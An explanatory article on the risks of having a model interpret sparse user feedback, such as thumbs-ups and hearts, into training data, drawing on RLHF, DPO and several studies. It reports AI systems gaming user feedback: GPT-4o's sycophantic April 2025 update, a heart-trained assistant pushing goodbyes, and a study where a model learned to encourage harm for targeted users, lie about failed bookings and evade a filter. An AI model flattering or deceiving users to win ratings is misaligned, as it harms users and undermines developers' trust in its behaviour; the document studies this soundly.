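# Risks of letting an AI model interpret sparse user feedback into training data

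## What happens between a thumbs-up and a training example?

In feedback interpretation, one language model infers what a person's reaction to an AI system's answer meant and writes that meaning in a form developers can use to train a model. Developers do this because users of assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI rarely give feedback on answers, and when they do, they often just click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button without giving a reason. A model can supply a reason in seconds, and can do so for millions of conversations. Its output then looks like a record of what users want, but some of it may be the model's own guesses, which the next model also learns from.

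### How models learn from preferences

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to shift its behaviour. In the simplest form, developers supply questions with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers.

Most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. A preference pair records a question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Under the usual rule, if two answers score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores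 until the predictions fit the recorded picks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on preference pairs without a reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen answer relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model as the reference point. Many systems that learn from user reactions use DPO because it needs less compute than RLHF and is more stable.

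Distillation means training one model (the student) on the output of another (the teacher), so that the student takes on the teacher's behaviour. Developers mostly use it to make a small model act like a large one. A model that writes out "what the user wanted" is also a teacher, because another model learns from its text. The training works the same way whether that text comes from the user's wishes or from the teacher's habits.

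In ordinary RLHF, paid annotators follow written guidelines to choose the better responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, object that annotators may not share the priorities of everyday users. Their team at Meta used feedback from users directly. They labelled each Meta AI response 1 if a user had put a heart on it and 0 if not, then trained a reward model to predict the hearts. No model wrote out what a heart meant, though the labels treat silence as the opposite of a heart, which is a kind of interpretation. Training directly on user feedback can go wrong, as it did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the assistant conspicuously flattering. It also gives developers a score without the reason behind it. Developers who want the reason use another model to interpret the feedback before training.

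### The path of one click

Suppose a user asks an assistant how to rename the files in a folder using Python. The answer opens by calling this a great question, gives six lines of working code, and stops. The user clicks thumbs-up and closes the window. An AI model then interprets the click and draws a lesson from it, the assistant is trained on that lesson, and users react to its new answers.

A reaction is anything a user does that bears on an answer's quality, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, an edit, a retry, or a follow-up message. Some reactions are quite informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who receives a plot and asks the assistant to label the y-axis. A developer can learn from this request both that something was missing and what it was. Feedback is sparse when reactions are rare or carry little content. The thumbs-up on the Python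 answer is about as sparse as feedback can be.

Next, a model called the interpreter receives the logged exchange, the click, and an instruction to work out what the user liked. It writes that "users prefer concise answers with runnable code".

At this step, the interpreting model adds content that the user, who only expressed approval, did not type. It uses the plural "users", treats length and the code as important, and leaves out the opening compliment, which implies that the compliment didn't matter. Each of these additions may be sound.

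The sentence is a lesson, meaning anything an interpreter produces for later use. A lesson can also be a revised answer, a score, a rubric (a list of marking criteria) or a memory note that the assistant consults in later conversations. To train on this sentence, a developer might have a model rewrite a thousand old answers to other questions so that they are shorter and contain code, mark each rewrite as chosen and each original as rejected, and run DPO. None of the people who asked those questions need to have given feedback.

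Working systems follow roughly this pattern. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier one in which GPT-4 detects that a user is dissatisfied, summarises the user's preferences and helps produce an improved answer. The improved answer becomes the chosen half of a pair, and the answer that displeased the user becomes the rejected half. The user's complaint is direct evidence for the rejected half, but a model writes the chosen half, and the complaint only prompts that answer and perhaps indicates what to change.

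After training, the assistant gives shorter answers with more code. Users react to those answers, and their reactions go to an interpreter, which may by then be a model trained partly on earlier lessons. Users can react only to what the assistant shows them, so if long explanations have disappeared, no one can give them a thumbs-up.

The original thumbs-up could have several other explanations. The user may have liked only the code, and would have liked it just as much with three pages of explanation around it. The user may have enjoyed being told that the question was great. The click may also have been a courtesy. Han and colleagues observed that hearts on Meta AI cluster in emotional companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that people often use them to end a conversation on a warm note. Hearts may be used differently from thumbs-ups, and a coding question is less personal,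 so this finding only makes courtesy a plausible explanation here.

Each of these explanations calls for different training. If the user liked only the code, the assistant should keep giving code and leave its length alone. If the user liked the compliment, the lesson is that compliments please users, which a developer may well prefer not to act on. If the user clicked out of courtesy, there is nothing to learn from the click. The interpreter wrote the explanation that best fits a style guide for programmers, which is reason enough to ask where that explanation came from.

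### How rare the clicks are

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1–3% of users give feedback such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, citing Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues did not measure this figure; they cite only a guide that Nebuly, a software vendor, published on its blog in May 2024. The figure may be about right, but a company's blog post is weak evidence for it, and logs provide better evidence.

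The best figures on how often users give feedback come from inside Google. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of a coding assistant's logs for 372 professional developers, drawn at random from those who had made more than ten requests. The developers had about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns in total. They used the thumbs on about 200 turns (0.6%), in about 120 conversations (2%). At Meta, Han and colleagues report that users gave hearts to about 0.1% of all the assistant's messages.

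These rates are based on different units, and the 1–3% figure is a percentage of people. The 120 rated conversations in the Google logs could have come from nearly a third of the 372 developers or from a few who rated often. The rate per answer matters most for training, and on this evidence it is well under 1%.

*Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of ChatGPT's feedback features, surveyed 526 people. Of these, 76% reported giving thumbs feedback, and just over half of that group said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. These self-reports are hard to reconcile with any usage log. People probably overestimate how often they click, and a survey about feedback may attract those who give it.

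Nam and colleagues attribute the low rates to a lack of motivation, because users have to stop working to rate an answer. *Feedback by Design* (2026), summarizing earlier research, describes thumbs and short replies as sparse, noisy, and skewed toward plain acceptance or rejection. It adds that most existing methods treat feedback as a label on a turn, without accounting for why users give so little detail.

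Written reactions are far more common than clicks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, annotated a sample of public chat logs by hand. Of the 223 conversations left after filtering, 77 contained some explicit comment on an answer, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a thank-you. Only 9 of the 101 comments were positive. The Google logs show a similar imbalance, with about 7% of turns negative in tone and 1% positive. As Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out, this is because correcting the assistant helps users get what they came for, and praising it does not. So an interpreter usually has words to work with when a user is unhappy, but often has only a click or nothing when a user is pleased, as in the Python case.

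Models make mistakes interpreting feedback even when it includes text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to find feedback comments automatically. It flagged 134, of which 58 matched the human annotation, and missed 43 of the 101 comments in that annotation. In the Google study, the model's label for a turn's tone agreed with the human label in 75% of cases, and in 69% for turns with a positive tone. Both studies used models that are now about two years old or older. Current models would very likely read text better, but that helps less with a thumbs-up, which contains no text.

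### What can be wrong with a lesson

Fidelity is the degree to which a lesson both matches what the user meant and depends on what the user did. The second condition is necessary because a lesson can match the user's wishes by luck.

The half about dependence concerns the interpreter's prior, which is what it would have assumed about users before seeing the reaction. A model trained on a lot of advice about technical writing will presumably tend to assume that people like short answers with working code. If it writes that assumption down after a click that didn't particularly support it, and the training data records it as user feedback, the interpreter's prior has been laundered, meaning it is presented as something users expressed. A developer can do this unintentionally by labelling a column "user preference" and never checking what the column depends on.

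Interpretive drift is a slower problem, in which stored lessons move further from what users meant as systems generalise, summarise and reuse them. A system might shorten "Users prefer concise answers with runnable code" to "be concise", and a later model might then apply that to someone asking how to tell a parent about a diagnosis. Each step is small, but by the end the Python user's thumbs-up is treated as evidence for how to deliver bad news.

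People who object to interpreted feedback tend to run together three complaints that call for different evidence and different repairs.

One complaint is that the interpreter draws the wrong lesson, attributing the Python user's thumbs-up to the code when the user liked the compliment. Developers could check by asking the user, or by watching what the same user does when the code comes without the compliment. A more careful interpreter, or one that can return "unclear" instead of a preference, might fix this.

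Another fault is that the lesson is right but did not come from the user. Suppose the Python user does want short answers with code, but the interpreter would have written the same lesson after a thumbs-down or no click at all. Asking the user will not reveal this, because the user will agree with the lesson. The only way to tell whether the lesson depends on the reaction is to change the reaction and keep the conversation the same. The fault is easy to dismiss because it does no harm in a single example, but it does harm across many. Ten thousand such lessons look like ten thousand users' votes but contain only one model's opinion, and where that opinion is mistaken, the data will contain no evidence against it. The developer has also collected and processed users' conversations to obtain something the model could have written without them.

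The remaining complaint is that the lesson is right for this user but not for others. A working programmer in a hurry may want six lines of code and no explanation, while a student with the same question wants to know why the loop is there. The interpreter may have interpreted this user's feedback correctly and erred only in applying the lesson to all users. Storing the lesson as a note about that person would avoid the error. More clicks would help only if the people who click resemble those who don't, and there is reason to doubt that. Wang and colleagues hold that people who give explicit feedback tend toward extreme opinions, though they offer no data for it, and the clustering of hearts at Meta shows that some kinds of conversation draw far more reactions than others.

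Even if the model interpreted feedback accurately, avoiding error and false attribution, the developer would still have to decide whether to train on it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* includes a case of a user who approved of an answer obtained by a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety rules. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, describes people who accepted ready-made personal messages with replies like "perfect". It also found about 50 instances of people sending partners, relatives and former partners messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and then regretting it, in some cases because the words had not felt like their own.

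## Why not train on the clicks directly?

Training on raw clicks avoids laundering, because no model interprets the feedback before it becomes training data. The label records only that somebody clicked. But developers and researchers who have trained models this way, on real or simulated users, found that the models became better at getting clicks and worse at other things that mattered.

### Hearts and goodbyes

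Han and colleagues at Meta, who had built a model to predict hearts, used it to train an assistant. They scored answers for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, and made three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on hearts: 0 (baseline), 0.1 (moderate) or 0.3 (aggressive). Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. They randomly assigned real users to the versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The moderate version collected 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and the aggressive one 28% more. The helpfulness score, which comes from a model of annotators' judgements, fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one.

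The aggressive version also tried to end conversations more often. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation the assistant kept signing off while the user typed gibberish. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This happened because people often leave a heart as a conversation closes, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. A person reading the logs would guess that the heart was for the conversation, not the word "bye", but a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels learns only that hearts and "bye" tend to occur together.

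The hearts carried information, but mostly about tone. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. But the heart-trained assistants were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the predictor was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones.

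### The GPT-4o update

Clicks contributed to a much larger failure in April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

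OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. According to that account, OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, and the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

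This case does not prove that training on clicks produces flattery, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI named several changes and reported no comparison in which only the thumbs signal differed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from that signal. The Meta experiment is better evidence about clicks because it changed only a single weight.

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good, as did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could hold up a launch. It relied on the good test results and launched the model. But its A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as side-by-side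 preferences and usage patterns. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers have improved.

OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". This is a good argument for interpreting feedback, but OpenAI did not propose that a model should do it. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations, give more weight to hands-on testing, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the metrics look good.

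### Models that learned whom to please

Several months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had simulated what might happen if some users rewarded harmful answers (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations. They used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which resembles DPO but needs only single answers marked good or bad, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

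The simulated conversations began from 128,000 different openings in four settings: therapy-style talks, travel and other bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. In the booking setting, the tool returned an error the user could not see, and the model learned to claim the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

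The team got these results by assuming that every user would reward the bad answer. In the therapy setting, they then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. After this training, it scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

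Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove the harmful ones from training, whatever rating the user had given. This filter puts a model between the click and the training data, much as an interpreter does, and it often helped. In the booking setting, though, the filter stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which the filter was worse at catching.

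The study shows what training can do if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users into the prompts and concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The models are also small and now old, although the effect appeared in Google's larger Gemma-2 models too. Some evidence from real users' ratings is consistent with the study's findings. *Who's in Charge?* uses the term *disempowerment potential* for conversations in which an assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make their value judgements for them or take over their decisions, most often by validating what they already think. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-ups than the average conversation with Claude. The share was below average where there were signs that users had gone on to act or judge against their own values. A click made during the conversation cannot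 reflect regret that comes later.

### A smaller job for click predictors

A different Meta team used click predictors only to help choose training examples. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried predicting five user reactions: a reply within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and explicit written feedback. It kept only the predictors for replies and thumbs-ups.

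The team gives four reasons for not using the predictors as a direct reward in reinforcement learning:

- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the assistant asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictor prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the predictor favours flattery.
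- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can score well by recognising the kind of conversation without judging the answer.
- The predictor gives too much weight to how satisfied the user already seemed in earlier turns.

The second of these repeats the goodbye problem in a different product. A failed release also influenced the decision. Version 12 beat its predecessor in 70.7% of the reward models' comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and when real users tried it, their depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Those reward models had learned from annotators' preferences, so the problem is not limited to clicks, and any learned score becomes unreliable when training optimizes too hard for it.

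CharacterFlywheel chooses training examples by generating several candidate answers to a real user's message, scoring them, and keeping the best one if it clears a threshold. The click predictors contribute to the ranking, but the main score comes from the judgements of trained annotators. A flawed predictor can therefore only favour answers that existing models already write. This is safer than direct reinforcement learning, but it can still fail. Han and colleagues also trained on the best of four candidates, over roughly 10,000 steps, and their model still produced the goodbyes. The small role of the clicks in CharacterFlywheel probably matters more than the selection method.

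The approach worked for Meta's purposes, as seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. But engagement was the goal, so a user who kept chatting counted as a success. With a coding assistant, a quick reply often means the answer failed. Meta also relied on annotators to read the conversations, which costs far more than having a model read them. Avoiding that expense is a large part of an interpreter's appeal.

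### Who clicks

Training on clicks also treats the preferences of people who click as representative of those who don't, and little is known about who clicks. In the survey behind *Constraining Participation*, more than three quarters of respondents were under 35 and 63% were men, but the researchers recruited partly through AI forums, so these figures may reflect the forums' membership more than the people who click. The paper argues more convincingly that the buttons encourage users to judge performance quickly and individually, and give them no way to discuss an answer with one another.

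A better-documented problem is that unhappy users give feedback more often than happy ones. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers on one topic and receives 80 thumbs-ups and 80 thumbs-downs. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, half the answers were good. But the counts would be the same if 8,000 answers were good and 1% of satisfied users and 4% of dissatisfied users clicked.

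Let *q* be the share of good answers, *r₊* the rate at which satisfied users click and *r₋* the rate for dissatisfied users. Among *n* answers, the expected number of thumbs-ups is *U* = *n·q·r₊*, and the expected number of thumbs-downs is *D* = *n·(1 − q)·r₋*. Dividing one by the other gives

*q*/(1 − *q*) = (*U*/*D*) × (*r₋*/*r₊*).

The logs supply *U*/*D* but not *r₋*/*r₊*. Collecting more clicks would not help, because there are two equations and three unknowns.

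*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) fills the gap with assumptions about how often users click. The method groups conversations by topic and estimates the quality of answers in each group with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which uses data from other topics to inform the estimates for topics with few clicks. It then averages the estimates, weighting each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of clicks. The model starts from the rough assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users click and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Both figures can change as data comes in. The model makes no comparable assumption about how good the answers are.

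They tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several models. They counted high-scoring answers as good, then simulated users who clicked on some of the answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to click as satisfied ones.

| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62.5% |
| Raw share of thumbs-ups | 26.2% |
| Reweighting by how often each topic gets clicks | 37.9% |
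| Hierarchical model with only weak assumptions about clicking | 30.0% |
| Hierarchical model with the informed assumptions | 54.8% |

The informed model's 95% interval was wide, from 38% to 72%, but it included the true value. Its intervals also included the true value in all 50 repetitions with new simulated clicks.

The test conditions were favourable to the model. The simulation drew satisfied users' click rates from a range of 2–12%, whose midpoint is the 7% assumed in the model. Simulated users reacted to about 17% of answers, while rates in the Google and Meta logs are well under 1%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the correction increased the error from 2.5 points for the raw average to 12.5. Morandi and Viswanathan advise developers to recalibrate the assumptions for their own product, which would help with some of these problems.

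The simulated users also gave a thumbs-up only to good answers, never to flattery. The method therefore corrects for who clicks but relies on the assumption that a thumbs-up means the answer was good. It estimates how good answers are on average, which is useful for monitoring, but training also requires knowing what to change.

### What a score throws away

Another argument for interpretation is that a score is a poor summary of what an evaluator thinks. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's ganache and chocolate shavings and wants many more cherries, but records only "4/5". The baker learns that this cake was better than one that scored 3, but not that it needs more cherries. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it reduces a detailed assessment to one number.

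The post presents a test of this idea. In *Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025), a language model repeatedly revised a piece of text, such as a prompt or a molecule's written formula. After each revision, an evaluator picked the better version and explained why, and the model used all the explanations so far to write the next one. The model's weights never changed. In the molecule experiments, the explanations drew on chemistry software and databases of known compounds. The score combined how strongly a molecule should bind to a protein with how suitable it would be as a drug.

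Detailed explanations evidently help a great deal when they describe the right molecule. The full method averaged 9.91 across six proteins. When the model learned only whether each new molecule was better than the last, the average was 8.17. Generating molecules with no feedback and keeping the best gave 8.13, so knowing the winner without the reasons added almost nothing on average. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the explanations among the molecules, the average fell to 7.81, slightly worse than with no feedback, although shuffled explanations did better than no feedback on three of the six proteins.

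This supports using what users write. Reducing the request for a y-axis label to a thumbs-down would discard the user's reason for being dissatisfied, which is why many systems learn from written follow-ups.

The cake judge example does not support interpreting a click that comes with no explanation. The judge had reasons, and someone could learn them by asking. The user who clicked thumbs-up on the Python answer may never have put a reason into words, and any reason they had is not in the log, so training directly on the click does not discard it. Direct training can also use the conversation. Meta's heart predictor, for example, received up to ten turns of it along with the answer.

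An interpreter given the same log has no more information about that user, so any reason it gives for the feedback has to come from its general assumptions about people. Those assumptions can be valuable. For example, a capable model could probably infer that wanting the assistant to say "bye" is not why users give hearts.

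## How do systems turn reactions into lessons?

Interpreters differ in how much they add to a reaction. Some only mark the words in which a user complained. Others state a preference, write a new answer to fit it, and judge whether the new answer is better. The more of these steps a model performs, the more its own assumptions can affect the training data.

### Finding feedback in chat logs

The most modest interpreters sort messages. In 2024 Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, a description of five things users do after an answer. These are the five, with their counts among the 101 comments found by hand:

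- repeating or rephrasing the request (37)
- asking for clarification, as in "Are you sure?" (24)
- pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it (18)
- pointing out an error without explaining it (13)
- thanking or praising the assistant (9)

Mixtral had to copy the user's words and name the category. A script then checked that the quotation appeared in one of the user's messages and discarded it if it didn't. This prevented the model from inventing comments, though it could still misread them. It put 38 of the 58 comments it found into the right category, and it never mislabeled praise as complaint or complaint as praise. Some of its errors were debatable. For example, when an assistant had described how it worked and the user asked "Can I make you on my own computer?", Mixtral labeled this a request for clarification, while the human annotator labeled it a new question.

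The prompt introduces all five categories as things users do after the assistant has made an error. That description fits a thank-you poorly, and it may have pushed the model towards finding complaints.

This method produced 173,859 comments from a million conversations, with about 15 negative comments for each positive one. The researchers then trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised, and a human annotator preferred the trained versions to the originals in 69–82% of comparisons. But the originals were base models with no training as assistants, and almost any collection of decent chat answers would have improved them. The result shows that the data is usable, but not that choosing answers users had praised made a difference.

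*WildReward* (2026) describes a more recent dataset of this type, with 186,000 answers labelled for quality using real conversations. Its pipeline drops neutral and ambiguous cases and separately validates justified safety refusals, presumably so that an annoyed reply to a proper refusal doesn't count against it. Both steps are sensible, and both affect which user reactions count.

### Writing the answer the user should have had

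Labels alone don't show a developer what a better answer would have been. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 supply the better answers. They worked with about 149,000 multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT.

GPT-4 checks each user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise. An earlier project derived these signs by having GPT-4 generalise from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. GPT-4 then summarises what the user seems to prefer, for example concise and direct answers, and answers the original request again with the summary as its system prompt and an added instruction to respond safely. The new answer and the one that displeased the user form a preference pair.

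The model's judgement enters at every step, and the first step, detecting whether users are satisfied, is already shaky. Human annotators and GPT-4 agreed fairly well on satisfaction (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50). Human annotators agreed with each other about as well as they did with GPT-4. Dissatisfaction was also much more common, with 13,582 conversations labelled as dissatisfied and 5,447 as satisfied.

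Shi and colleagues checked 500 pairs of answers by asking GPT-4 which answer in each pair was better. Without the summary of the user's preferences, GPT-4 often favoured the answer written without knowledge of those preferences. With the summary as a checklist, it favoured more than 70% of the answers it had written using the summary. The first result is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the summaries contain something other than GPT-4's general taste. The second shows only that the new answers follow the summary, not that the summary is true of the user, because the same summary guided both the writing and the judging.

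In a comparison of datasets, Shi and colleagues list "In-situ Users" as the source of their dataset's feedback and GPT-4 as the source of UltraFeedback's. Elsewhere they call their pairs "semi-synthetic", which is more accurate.

A year later, Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta built a similar pipeline, described in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They had GPT-4o sort every user message in WildChat. It classed 26.5% as renewed attempts that contained feedback, 4.8% as renewed attempts without any, and only 1.25% as positive. The rest were first requests and new requests. When a message contained feedback, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, revised the earlier answer. The team then used DPO to train the same model to prefer the revision.

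This pipeline also writes a persona for each user, a short description of lasting preferences drawn from that person's whole history. The model found a clear tone preference for 89% of 5,000 users, nearly always for serious and formal answers. Few people tell a chatbot what tone they like, so the model must have inferred many of these preferences from the kind of thing users asked for. But someone who wants help with a formal letter may not want a formal assistant.

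The persona lets the system learn from requests that drew no useful follow-up. For each of these requests, the model writes 64 candidate answers, a reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. The user's reactions to answers affect this pair only through the persona.

Filtering produced the most informative result. Jin and colleagues discarded any revision that the reward model scored below the original answer, and applied a second filter for overall quality. Training on the filtered revisions improved results by 23.4 points on a test built around individual users and 17.7 on standard benchmarks, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 without the filters. The team attributes the difference to noise in real conversations, which include poor prompts and feedback that is harmful or contradicts the user's earlier requests. Noise is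 surely part of the explanation, but most of the benefit appeared only after a second model had selected which users' corrections to use. Models trained on revisions written without any feedback also improved considerably.

### Comparing a model with its own hindsight

*WildFeedback* and the Meta pipeline both need a model to write a new answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this step. Its method relies on the fact that a model usually does better once it has seen the user's complaint. It shows the model the complaint, measures how likely the model would now be to write its original answer, and trains the model to behave as if it had known the complaint in advance.

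A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Let *x* be the conversation so far, *y* the answer, *yᵢ* its *i*-th token, *y₍<ᵢ₎* the tokens before that one, and *o* the user's next message. Writing π for the model's probabilities, the advantage of a token is

*Aᵢ* = ln [ π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y₍<ᵢ₎*) / π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₍<ᵢ₎*) ].

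The numerator is the token's probability with the follow-up in the model's context, and the denominator is its probability without it. Suppose the answer on renaming files had continued with an explanation after the code, and the user replied "just the code, please". If the explanation's first token has a probability of 0.20 without that reply and 0.05 with it, its advantage is ln(0.05/0.20), or about −1.39, and training makes the token less likely. A token that rose from 0.20 to 0.30 would have an advantage of about +0.41, and training would make it more likely.

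The procedure runs as follows:

1. The model answers, and the system records the probability of each token.
2. The user sends another message. If the conversation ends instead, there is nothing to learn from that answer.
3. The same model scores the same answer again. This time the prompt includes the follow-up, which it describes as "a future user message" to use as a guide.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones.

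The same thing can be written as distillation, with the model in hindsight as the teacher and the ordinary model as the student. The loss is

*L* = Σᵢ KL( π(· | *x*, *y₍<ᵢ₎*) ‖ π̄(· | *x*, *o*, *y₍<ᵢ₎*) ).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. The bar over the second π means training treats the hindsight probabilities as a fixed target. In an example with only two possible tokens, their probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.80 before the follow-up and 0.05 and 0.95 after it. This position would then add 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.05) + 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.95), or about 0.14, to the loss. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that updating on the advantages of the tokens actually written gives the same gradient as this loss on average, if the model wrote the answer itself.

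The main experiment used 14,000 conversations from the *WildFeedback* data, which yielded about 50,000 sets of context, answer and follow-up. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not from the model being trained, so the loss is an approximation. Another version used 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat, without filtering for feedback.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B before | After filtered chats | After random chats | Qwen3-4B before | After filtered chats |
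|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 | 37.9 | 46.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 | 81.9 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 | 58.1 | 58.0 |

The larger Qwen model improved on every benchmark after training on filtered conversations. The smaller one gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Two versions of Olmo3-7B mostly improved by a point or less. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method works best when the model can reliably interpret follow-ups. These results fit that conclusion, but they cover only four models, and many of the differences are small.

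Copying the logged answers cannot explain the gains, because ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on those answers halved its AlpacaEval score, from 37.9 to 18.9. But GPT models judge AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, so the gains there reflect another model's judgments. IFEval is better evidence because a program can check whether its instructions were followed.

### What the hindsight ratio measures

The paper also gives a theoretical reason to expect the method to serve users. Its proposition is that, for a whole answer,

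ln [ π(*y* | *x*, *o*) / π(*y* | *x*) ] = *r*(*x*, *y*) − ln *Z*(*x*, *y*),

where *r* is a reward that the user has in mind but never states, and *Z* is a normalising term. If this held, training on the ratio would amount to giving users more of what they value.

The proof assumes that users choose a follow-up with probability *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) = *p*(*o* | *x*) e^*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) / *Z*(*x*, *y*), so they favour messages that bring them more reward. It also assumes that the model updates like an ideal Bayesian reasoner: π(*y* | *x*, *o*) = π(*y* | *x*) *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*o* | *x*). Dividing the second equation by π(*y* | *x*) leaves *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*) / *p*(*o* | *x*) on the right, which equals e^*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*) / *Z*(*x*, *y*) by the first equation. Taking logarithms and averaging over the follow-ups an answer might receive gives the result. Kleine Buening and colleagues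 call the assumptions idealised and point out that a language model doesn't literally perform Bayesian updating.

For complaints, even a true Bayesian would update in the wrong direction. The paper uses the example of a user who asks whether water is wet, demands YES or NO, and gets a full sentence. Suppose the model gives the sentence half the time and the single word half the time, and that 80% of users complain about the sentence and 2% about the word. A Bayesian who hears a complaint infers that the probability that the answer was the sentence is 0.40/0.41, or 98%. The log ratio for the sentence is then ln(0.98/0.50), about +0.67, so training would reinforce the answer that annoyed the user.

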